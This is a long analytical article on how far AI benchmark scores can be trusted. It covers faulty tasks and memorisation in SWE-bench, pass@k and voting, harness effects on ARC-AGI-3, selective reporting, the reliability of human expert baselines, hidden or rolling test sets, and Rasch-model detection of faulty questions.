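The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for a strong model, so its 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole test. The audit found faults in 82 of the test's 500 tasks, or about 16%. If none of the other tasks were faulty and no model could pass the faulty ones, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that only 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors.

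A model can pass some of the faulty tasks if it remembers the original repair, which is public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from version 4.1 of Django, the software being repaired. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, and each reproduced parts of original repairs or task descriptions.

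Memorized repairs distort scores more when the tests require a name that the task doesn't state. A model that has memorized the original repair can then beat one that wrote an equally good repair without having seen it. With fair tests, memorization would help a model only on tasks it could not otherwise solve. Passing all 31 tasks that require an unstated name adds 6.2 percentage points to a model's score, about as much as the best score rose in the six months before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

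OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents supervised by researchers then judged 200 of the 731 (27.4%) to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

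These faults can lower or raise scores. Many tests were too strict, but others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The agents called 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, but the best models had scored 80.3% overall, so they must have passed at least 56 of those 200 through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

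### One attempt or several

Even with a perfect grader, the score depends on how many attempts count. If a model makes *n* attempts at a question and gets *c* of them right, Kelly and colleagues use these formulas for a draw of *k* attempts:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The first formula gives the chance that at least one of the chosen attempts is right, and the second gives the chance that all of them are. Suppose a model gets three of six attempts right. Its pass@1 is 50%. Any four of the six must include at least one right answer and one wrong one, so its pass@4 is 100% and its pass^4 is 0%.

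On a multiple-choice test, pass@k rewards guessing. Someone who guesses blindly among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.75¹⁶). The measure is more informative on FrontierMath, where the answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions that are very hard to guess.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) shows how quickly the score grows with repeated attempts at the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers.

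| Attempts | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

Epoch AI then counted every problem that any model had solved in any of its 127 runs. The total was 165 problems, or 57%, almost twice the best score from a single run. No model available at the time could have scored 57%, and a user with 127 different answers would not have known which to trust. The figure was more useful as a forecast, because if a model solves a problem once, a later model can probably solve it reliably. Scores soon passed 57%, and by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the harder Tier 4.

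A developer can also have the model answer each question several times and submit its most common answer, which doesn't require knowing the answer key. This voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those where it has a consistent misconception. Suppose a model is choosing between two plausible options. If it picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of 15 independent attempts will be right 79% of the time, but if it does so only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 21% of the time.

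Reporting only the best of several attempts can also hide very bad ones. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same statistical task 20 times. Each time it had to write a program to analyse 7,700 datasets. Three of the programs did not run. Eight gave reasonably good results, but two had average errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations.

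### The setup around the model

The software that runs a model on a test, often called a harness or scaffold, sets the model's instructions, tools, memory and limits. Even small changes to these settings can affect the score. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath, the model exceeded the usual limit of 100,000 tokens on 3% of the problems. With ten times the limit, its score rose from 25% to 29%, although chance may account for some of the gain.

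On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI instructs models not to modify the tests. Without this instruction, a model might fail because it had renamed something while sensibly reorganising the code. Epoch AI improved its software, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and models' scores rose significantly. Testers have also left out tasks that would not run on their systems. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, while Epoch AI uses 484. These omissions usually matter little. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI omits would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard by 0.1 points.

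The largest known effects of test conditions come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. The test does not measure expert knowledge, but it has unusually good records of how the same model performs under different conditions.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to that setup, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

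OpenAI argues that these settings match how people use its models. According to The Decoder, the test's organiser, ARC Prize, replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both arguments are reasonable, because customers want to know how well a model works in the product, while researchers comparing models need to hold other conditions constant.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives these scores for different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

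| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the model's reasoning effort moved its score by up to 45 points on the standard setup but by only about three on the adapted one. The model also did better with no reasoning than with a little. A claim such as "reasoning adds 45 points" would therefore be true only of the standard setup.

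### Choosing which result to publish

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra quoted the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize had published the 62.7% score on the same day. Both results are genuine, but readers can easily compare the wrong pair. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, an apparent improvement of 92 points. On the standard setup, the score rose 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

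The same page lists GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, at 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that the model needed the adapted setup. The fair comparison is therefore with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in that setup, not its 62.7% without it.

Running a test at several settings and reporting the best result raises the score even if the settings make no real difference. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 12 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right and always gets the same result on the others. Luck alone changes its score by about 0.9 points from run to run. If a developer ran it once at each of five equally good settings and published the highest score, that score would be about one point too high on average. Averaging many runs at each setting would remove most of this advantage.

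Independent testing can show whether developers' choices have inflated their scores. For eight models released between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
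| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the largest is less than three points. This is good evidence that developers did not grossly exaggerate their scores on GPQA Diamond. Mistral had not published its own score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed.

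The comparison is less able to detect a small bias. Epoch AI's standard errors are so large that a single published score would stand out only if it were four to six points too high. These errors also appear to include the uncertainty from having only 198 questions, which largely cancels out when both testers use the same ones. A stricter analysis would use the variation between repeated runs. Six of the seven scores published by developers are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If developers and Epoch AI were equally likely to report the higher score, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in eight, so the pattern could be due to luck, a slightly better setup or mild selection of results.

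## Comparing model scores with human experts

A claim that a model outperforms experts depends on two scores, and the faults described so far mostly affect the model's. The experts' score can also be too low or too high for reasons that have little to do with their expertise, because it comes from particular people answering particular questions in a limited time.

### Where GPQA's 65% comes from

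Rein and colleagues collected GPQA's human scores while checking their questions. They had two specialists in the relevant field attempt each question to see whether experts would agree on the answer, and three skilled non-experts attempt it to see whether an outsider could find the answer online.

Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. A rough breakdown of the project's costs allows about 15 minutes for each expert check. The newsletter From the New World describes the non-experts as doctoral candidates in other fields. They could search the web freely and earn large bonuses for right answers, and spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

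The specialists' answers matched the answer key 65% of the time, and the non-experts' answers matched it 34% of the time. In a quarter of the cases where the specialists disagreed with the key, they said they had made a clear mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises their score to 74% (0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35). The higher figure helps estimate how many questions were sound, but 65% is fairer for comparison with models, because models get no credit for recognizing a mistake afterwards.

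The 65% and 34% scores cover every question the team collected, before any filtering, but Artificial Analysis shows them next to models' scores on the 198 Diamond questions. The non-experts' 34% can't be a Diamond score. Diamond includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, so their score on it can't exceed 33.3%.

The specialists scored 81.3% on Diamond, according to LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark details. Two specialists answered each question, and the selection rule allowed one of them to be wrong if that person had made a clear mistake. Summaries of the rule often suggest that both had to be right, which would have made the score 100%. A score of 81.3% means that both were right on about 124 questions and only one was right on the other 74.

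The 81.3% is a circular measure of expert ability, because Rein and colleagues used the same answers to choose the questions. Suppose that all questions are equally hard, that every specialist has a 65% chance of answering each one correctly, and that a quarter of wrong answers are clear mistakes. The rule would keep the 42% of questions that both specialists got right, and another 11% that one got right while the other made a clear mistake. Those specialists would score 89% on the kept questions, while new specialists would still score 65%. In reality, the filter also removes some faulty questions, so new specialists should do somewhat better on Diamond than on the full collection.

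The details that Kelly and colleagues published about their elementary test show the same effect. Individual people solved 80.3% of the 315 candidate prompts. The team then kept a sample of the prompts that at least three of four people had solved. The same people scored 90.8% on the 136 prompts in that sample.

OpenAI avoided the circularity by recruiting new experts. Its announcement of the o1 model, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says that experts with PhDs answered the Diamond questions and that o1 outscored them. A news report republished by Human Progress gives the experts' score as just under 70%. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a guide to running the test, gives 69.7% but credits the figure to the original GPQA paper. That seems to be a mistake, since the original specialists scored 81.3% on these questions. A score of 69.7% matches 138 correct answers out of 198, which would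 fit one expert having answered each question.

| Human score | Questions | Result | GPT-6 Astra's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original specialists | Full collection | 65% | 31 points |
| Original specialists, discounting clear mistakes | Full collection | 74% | 22 points |
| Original specialists | Diamond | 81.3% | 15 points |
| Experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | 69.7% | 27 points |

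The last row gives the best available comparison, because the people and the model answered the same questions, and nobody had chosen the questions based on those people's answers. But OpenAI's announcement leaves out how many experts took part, how much time they had, what they were paid and which tools they could use.

The same baseline gave much weaker support to the original claim about o1. The model scored 77.3% on a single attempt, 7.6 points above the experts. Under the rule for separate samples, a gap at these scores on 198 questions would have to be about 8.7 points to be statistically significant, although a question-by-question comparison might have shown whether the lead was more than chance. The lead also came largely from physics, where o1 scored 92.8%. It scored 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, so its overall lead was little evidence that it outperformed chemists.

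Later models have removed that doubt, but a model's settings can still determine whether it scores above or below the experts. The UK government's guide lists GPT-5.1 at 65.2%, below the experts, in a run that took about two minutes. Epoch AI had measured the older GPT-5 at 84.5%. GPT-5.1 probably scored low because it did little reasoning in that run.

### Virologists and the Virology Capabilities Test

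SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well AI models can give practical help with failed experiments. Its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

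For the baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions they had not seen before, from areas they had named as their expertise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. When SecureBio compared each virologist with o3 on only the questions that person was given, o3 outscored 94% of them.

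A score of 22% seems very low for specialists working in their own field. Much of the explanation is the marking. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the test-taker has to select all the true ones and none of the false ones. If *S*ᵢ is the correct set for question *i*, and *Ŝ*ᵢ is the set selected, then

accuracy = (number of questions with *Ŝ*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ) / *N*.

A test-taker who misjudges one statement gets no credit for the whole question. If a typical question had seven statements and errors were independent, experts who judged 81% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and a model that judged 89% correctly would score about 44%. The model's score would be twice as high, although its accuracy on individual statements would be only eight percentage points higher. The model would still have a real advantage, because it would make about two-fifths fewer errors.

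SecureBio suggests that models may also outscore individual experts because they are trained on the writing of the whole field, which could make them good at predicting what a group of specialists would agree on. Each answer in the key is one that a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts matched these answers less often than expected. SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key. If an answer in the key is wrong, it lowers the experts' scores as well as the models'.

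Newer models have moved further ahead. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, outperforming every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship model. By November, models that anyone can download had reached similar levels. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on four of SecureBio's tests, using only the text questions of a revised VCT.

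| Test | Expert reference | Best of the 13 open models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% (text questions: 21.1%) | 56.4% (text questions) | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 59.3% | about 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61.0% | not given |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 47.9% | 68% |

Several conditions in Reflection AI's comparison favoured the experts. They answered questions matched to their specialism, while the models had to answer every question in each test. VCT's experts could search the web, but the models had no tools. The models' refusals also counted as wrong. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, declined 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions, and its score rises from 37.9% to 39.8% without them. The models benefited from the experts' time limit and from the removal of questions that outsiders could look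 up, which experts would probably have found easy.

Comparing the model with each expert on that expert's own small set of questions is fairer but noisier. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions, too few for that exception to mean much. If many virologists answered only a few questions each on VCT, a few should have beaten a slightly better model by luck, which makes it more impressive that none beat GPT-5.5.

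Lennart Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025) covers a wider range of tests. Justen ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology benchmarks. On VCT's text questions, o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists, and several models matched or exceeded experts on other difficult tests, including the biology questions in GPQA. But scores on PubMedQA and on the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP levelled off well below 100%. Justen considers saturation and errors in the tests the likely reasons, and either could hide a real gap between experts and models.

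### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A model's ranking against humans can change with the comparison group, even if its score stays the same. In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated version of the bar exam, which Americans take to qualify as lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced that ranking to figures from the exam's February sitting in Illinois. Many of the February candidates had failed in July, and such repeat candidates score well below candidates in general.

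GPT-4 ranked at the 69th percentile among people who took the bar exam in a recent July, Tech Brew (2024) reports. Martínez estimated its rank at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers and about the 48th among those who passed. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez argues that people who passed are the right group for comparing GPT-4 with actual lawyers.

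None of this changed the score GPT-4 received in an earlier paper, 297 points, which was enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. But the claim that it outperformed nine in ten candidates depended on who the candidates were.

### What a fair comparison needs

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei and colleagues wrote a checklist for human baselines and used it to review 115 of them. They found widespread shortcomings in how researchers chose people, tested them and reported the results. In a sound comparison, people and models answer the same questions under similar conditions, or the researchers at least explain where the conditions differ.

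Which tools the human experts should have depends on the claim being tested. If a company wants to know whether a model could replace a reference book, experts without AI tools are a sensible baseline. If it wants to know whether the model could replace a specialist, the specialist should have the tools normally used at work, which increasingly include language models. Kelly and colleagues matched conditions strictly for their elementary prompts, giving human participants only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad because the models had no tools either.

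*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually well-documented expert baseline for three practical biology tasks, such as writing code for a laboratory robot. The researchers recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, checked their CVs, and required at least one year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and two in Python programming. Each participant had up to five hours for a task and earned $200 for finishing it. Participants could not use AI, and the researchers enforced the ban with screenshots and by comparing submissions with model-written answers.

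Time and pay can also affect an expert's score. The biologists spent 175 hours on 36 submissions, two of which the researchers excluded as incomplete. That is about 4.9 hours each, so nearly everyone must have worked up to the time limit, and more time might have raised their scores. At that pace they earned about $41 an hour, less than half the rate for GPQA's experts, and they were paid for finishing rather than for answering correctly.

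The number of people tested matters as much as the number of questions. *ABC-Bench* averaged the scores of between nine and thirteen biologists on each task, and the averages were 33%, 22% and 20%, with margins of 12, 7 and 9 points. If those margins are standard errors, the true average on the highest-scoring task could be from roughly 10% to 57%. A model that scored 60% on that task would probably be better than the average biologist, but one that scored 45% might not be.

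Paying people for correct answers encourages effort, but it also gives them a reason to cheat. Most people who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no reward for a high score, so they had little incentive to use a forbidden model, but also less reason to keep working on a hard question. GPQA paid bonuses for correct answers, and its non-experts worked well past the 20 minutes or so that the budget allowed.

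Readers can rarely check how a human baseline was measured. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images. Only 49 report a human baseline, and only one of those states how much time the people had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and which resources they could use. It also asks developers without a human baseline to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and some details were missing from every report.

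### The missing expert score for HLE

HLE has no expert baseline to support claims that a model beats human experts on it. Phan and colleagues published scores for models, along with an estimate that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. The remaining 84.6% is the share of answers that held up after a reviewer discussed them with the question's author. It isn't a human score, because a person answering alone could score far lower.

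An expert score on HLE could mean different things, because the questions span more than a hundred subjects. Suppose a specialist can answer 80% of the questions in a field that makes up 2% of the test, and 5% of all the others. That specialist would score 6.5% overall, while a panel with one such specialist for every field would score 80%. Either score could fairly appear in a table as "human experts", and a model at 65% would be far above the first and well below the second.

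Zhang and colleagues gave biology-related questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to novices, who scored 27.8% with help from language models. The best model working alone scored 21.1%. The researchers stopped collecting HLE results early because some participants found test questions posted in full online. The 27.8% figure therefore can't be used as an expert score.

### Scores, knowledge and work

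Scoring higher than a sample of experts isn't enough to show that a model knows more than experts, and showing that it does better work than they do takes even more evidence. People often draw both conclusions from the score.

The claim that models outscore human experts is well supported for GPQA Diamond and SecureBio's tests. The models' leads are too large to be explained by chance or any plausible flaw in the human baselines, though their exact size is uncertain.

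Whether a model that outscores experts also knows more than they do depends on how much of the field the questions cover. From the New World argues that GPQA measures very specific expertise, since its makers rejected questions that able generalists could answer, and that a high score doesn't show superior reasoning. The claim about reasoning goes too far, because specialist problems can require reasoning as well as expertise. But specialists also know many things that the test doesn't cover.

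A higher score doesn't mean that the model knows everything the experts know. *ARFBench* (2026), a test about diagnosing software failures, reports that models and experts largely made different mistakes, though only four people took part. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-6 Astra misses only about seven questions, so an expert could correctly answer at most about seven that it gets wrong. On VCT, GPT-5.6 Sol misses almost half, so an expert who scores 22% could in principle be right mostly on questions that the model gets wrong.

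Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows most clearly that people can outscore experts without having their knowledge. The participants who took the written tests came from backgrounds such as English and philosophy. On VCT, they scored 5.1% with ordinary web access and 27.7% with language models, compared with the experts' 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 41.3% with language models, compared with the experts' 31.0%. They got good answers from the models without becoming virologists, and on many tests the models scored higher on their own.

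Saying that a model does better work than an expert is a much larger claim than saying it scores higher on a test, because a job also involves choosing the problem, noticing that something has gone wrong and carrying out the physical steps. Zhang and colleagues tested only tasks on a computer and regard the effect in real laboratories as an open question. SecureBio's biologists found GPT-5.6 Sol impressive in technical conversations, but they still had to make up for its limits in judgement and perspective. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not functionally replace rare experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons. The SecureBio and Anthropic assessments rest partly on human judgement, so they are harder to reproduce than a test score, but they are more direct evidence of whether a model can do an expert's work.

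Tasks that resemble real work can narrow the gap between test scores and professional ability. In one of SecureBio's tests, a model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. Comparing the model with biologists given the same papers and computers would reveal more about professional work than another set of exam questions.

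Strong evidence of ability can also come from outside tests. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), in The Quantum Insider, reports that the company's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) adds that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs, and that human experts have worked through it. There was no stored answer to memorise, and the result doesn't depend on a comparison with an expert baseline. A model can therefore be strong even if its comparison with experts on GPQA or VCT is faulty, though a proof in quantum computing theory doesn't show that it could run a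 virology laboratory.

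## Fresh, hidden and reweighted question sets

Correcting a test one question at a time is slow, and the corrected questions can leak just as the originals did. Other remedies apply to a whole test. Test makers can replace its questions, keep them secret, or use statistics to work out how much each one reveals about a model.

### Replacing the questions

LiveBench bases many of its questions on recent material, such as new mathematics competitions and news articles. A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. GSM1k was a one-time replacement for an old arithmetic test, while LiveBench and the planned HLE-Rolling are meant to keep replacing their questions.

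Fresh questions protect less against leaks as they age. If the makers replace a quarter of a test every three months, its oldest questions have been public for nearly a year, long enough to reach a new model's training data. A tester could count only the questions written after each model's training ended, but models would then be scored on different questions, and developers don't always disclose when training ended.

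New questions also have to be about as hard as the old ones. Suppose model A scores 80% on one edition of a test and model B scores 75% on the next. B seems worse, but if A gets only 60% on the new edition, B is 15 points ahead. As with GSM1k, either harder questions or memorised answers could explain A's fall. Testing an older model that finished training before either edition came out can help show which explanation is right. If its score falls about as steeply as A's, the new questions are probably harder. If its score barely changes, memorisation is more likely.

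The way organisers choose questions can also make each edition harder than the last. If HLE-Rolling's organisers admit only questions that the latest models fail, as they did for HLE, the best models might score 40% on every edition even as they improve rapidly.

Fixing errors in a test also creates a new version of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. GPT-5's 2025 score of 29% is therefore not comparable with scores on the current version, and a fair comparison would require running GPT-5 again.

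New questions are also expensive. The host of Epoch AI's podcast says hard tests cost millions of dollars to build. Tom Adamczewski replies that the expense is justified if knowing what AI can do also becomes more valuable. Greg Burnham recommends trying a few sample tasks on current models before spending months on the rest.

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that the market will supply too few good tests, because a test's maker pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. They also argue that replacing questions will become ever more expensive as models improve, because few people can write questions at the frontier. Their mathematical model assumes this steep rise in cost, so it isn't evidence that the rise will happen. Their pay data come from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour and would benefit if test makers needed more of it.

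### Who can see a hidden test

HLE's organisers keep some questions private, partly to check whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones. The check works only if the two sets have equally reliable answer keys, but outsiders can report errors only in the public set. Suppose that 15% of the public keys and 25% of the private keys are wrong. A model that correctly answers 75% of the questions with correct keys, and matches the key on 10% of the others, would score 65.3% on the public set and 58.8% on the private one. It would look as if it had memorised public answers even if it hadn't.

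A hidden test may also be visible to a company whose models it ranks. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns FrontierMath's 300 core problems. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI remains free to test any company's models and publish the results.

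Epoch AI admitted that it had not explained this arrangement clearly enough, including to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. In its reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said that its contract limited what it could disclose and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal. OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide its work developing the o1 and o3 models.

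A developer that has seen a test can benefit even if it doesn't train a model on the questions. It could choose the version of its model that scores best, or find out which branches of mathematics need more work. Competitors that haven't seen the problems can't do either.

The holdout set would reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves about half the problems, and OpenAI can see the solutions to 240 of them but not to the other 50. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.25/240 + 0.25/50), or 7.8 points. The model would have to score about 15 points higher on the visible problems for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing this gap with the gap for other companies' models would show whether the holdout problems are just harder.

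Testing a model can reveal secret questions. As *The evolving landscape of LLM evaluation* points out, anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's servers sends the questions to that developer. The answer key stays with the tester, but the developer could ask experts or a stronger model for the answers. A contract can forbid the developer to store the questions, but the tester has to trust that it complies. Testers can avoid this risk with open models by running them on their own computers.

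Secrecy also means fewer people can find mistakes. Only twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, so outsiders could not have found most of the errors that Epoch AI corrected in June. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing how experts write, check and replace them. A test maker could also publish each batch of questions when it retires them, so that outsiders could at least audit past scores.

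These methods do not necessarily make a test last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private tests, though only four of their 60 tests were private. They also compared the tests at a single point in time, so they did not directly measure how fast any of them saturated. They suggest that developers can adapt to a hidden test once they know its general character. The models may also have simply become good enough to answer the questions, which secrecy cannot prevent. Both explanations fit FrontierMath, where scores approached 100% even though most of the problems were hidden.

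### Estimating difficulty and ability together

A percentage gives every question the same weight, however hard it is. An item response model instead estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the simplest version, called the Rasch model:

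P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *z*)).

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The table shows the chances for a strong model with *θ* = 2 and a weak one with *θ* = 0.

| Question | Difficulty | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 95% | 73% |
| Medium | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Hard | 3 | 27% | 5% |
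| Expected score | | 65% | 35% |

In practice, nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance. A program searches for the values that best fit the recorded answers.

The formula makes it easier to compare editions of a test. If the questions within each edition are equally hard, Model A's fall from 80% to 60% corresponds to a rise of 0.98 in difficulty. A weaker model that scored 50% on the old edition should then score about 27% on the new one, a drop of 23 points compared with A's 20. If it scores much higher than 27%, A's fall probably has another cause, such as memorised answers to the old questions.

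A question measures a model's ability most precisely when its difficulty is close to that ability. In the Rasch model, the information a question provides is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. A question that a model has a 96% chance of solving provides 0.038, compared with 0.25 for one it has an even chance of solving. Between six and seven of the easy questions therefore provide as much information as one well-matched question.

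Under the Rasch model, two language models that answer equally many questions correctly on the same test get the same ability estimate, whichever questions they got right. Truong and colleagues also prove the reverse, so anyone who treats the total score as a complete summary of ability is implicitly assuming the Rasch model.

A more flexible version multiplies *θ* − *z* by a slope, which is larger for questions that separate strong and weak models more sharply. Each correct answer then counts in proportion to the question's slope. On a test of three questions with slopes of 1, 1 and 2, a model that solves only the third has the same estimated ability as one that solves only the first two, although their ordinary scores would be 33% and 67%.

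### Finding faulty questions

In the Rasch model, greater ability always raises the chance of a correct answer, so language models that do well on one question should tend to do well on the others. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key or the grader may be at fault. In this invented example, 1 is a correct answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
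|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Models that solved more of the other questions tended to do worse on question 4 (a correlation of −0.91), so an expert should check that question. With only five models, the pattern could still be chance.

Truong and colleagues used a related correlation to flag suspicious questions in nine tests, including GSM8K, MedQA and parts of MMLU, with results from 40 to 91 models on each. Reviewers then examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each test. In the test where the method worked best, they confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 (84%).

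That figure is the method's precision, the share of flagged questions that were faulty. It doesn't show how many faulty questions the method missed. An earlier audit had labelled 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as faulty, so a list of 50 could not have included them all. The method did lead a reviewer to 16 faulty questions that the audit had missed.

Precision also has to be compared with what random checking would find. When Truong's team reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K, about 30 were faulty, nearly all because of the grader. On one question, it accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question had two decimal places. With about 30% of questions faulty, 50 chosen at random would include about 15 faulty ones.

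The team also asked OpenAI's o1 to review those 100 questions, and reports 98% precision. With about 30 faulty questions, the closest possible values are roughly 97% and 100%, so the figure may instead be the share of all 100 questions that o1 judged correctly. A model could still save experts much of the work of reading long responses for grading errors.

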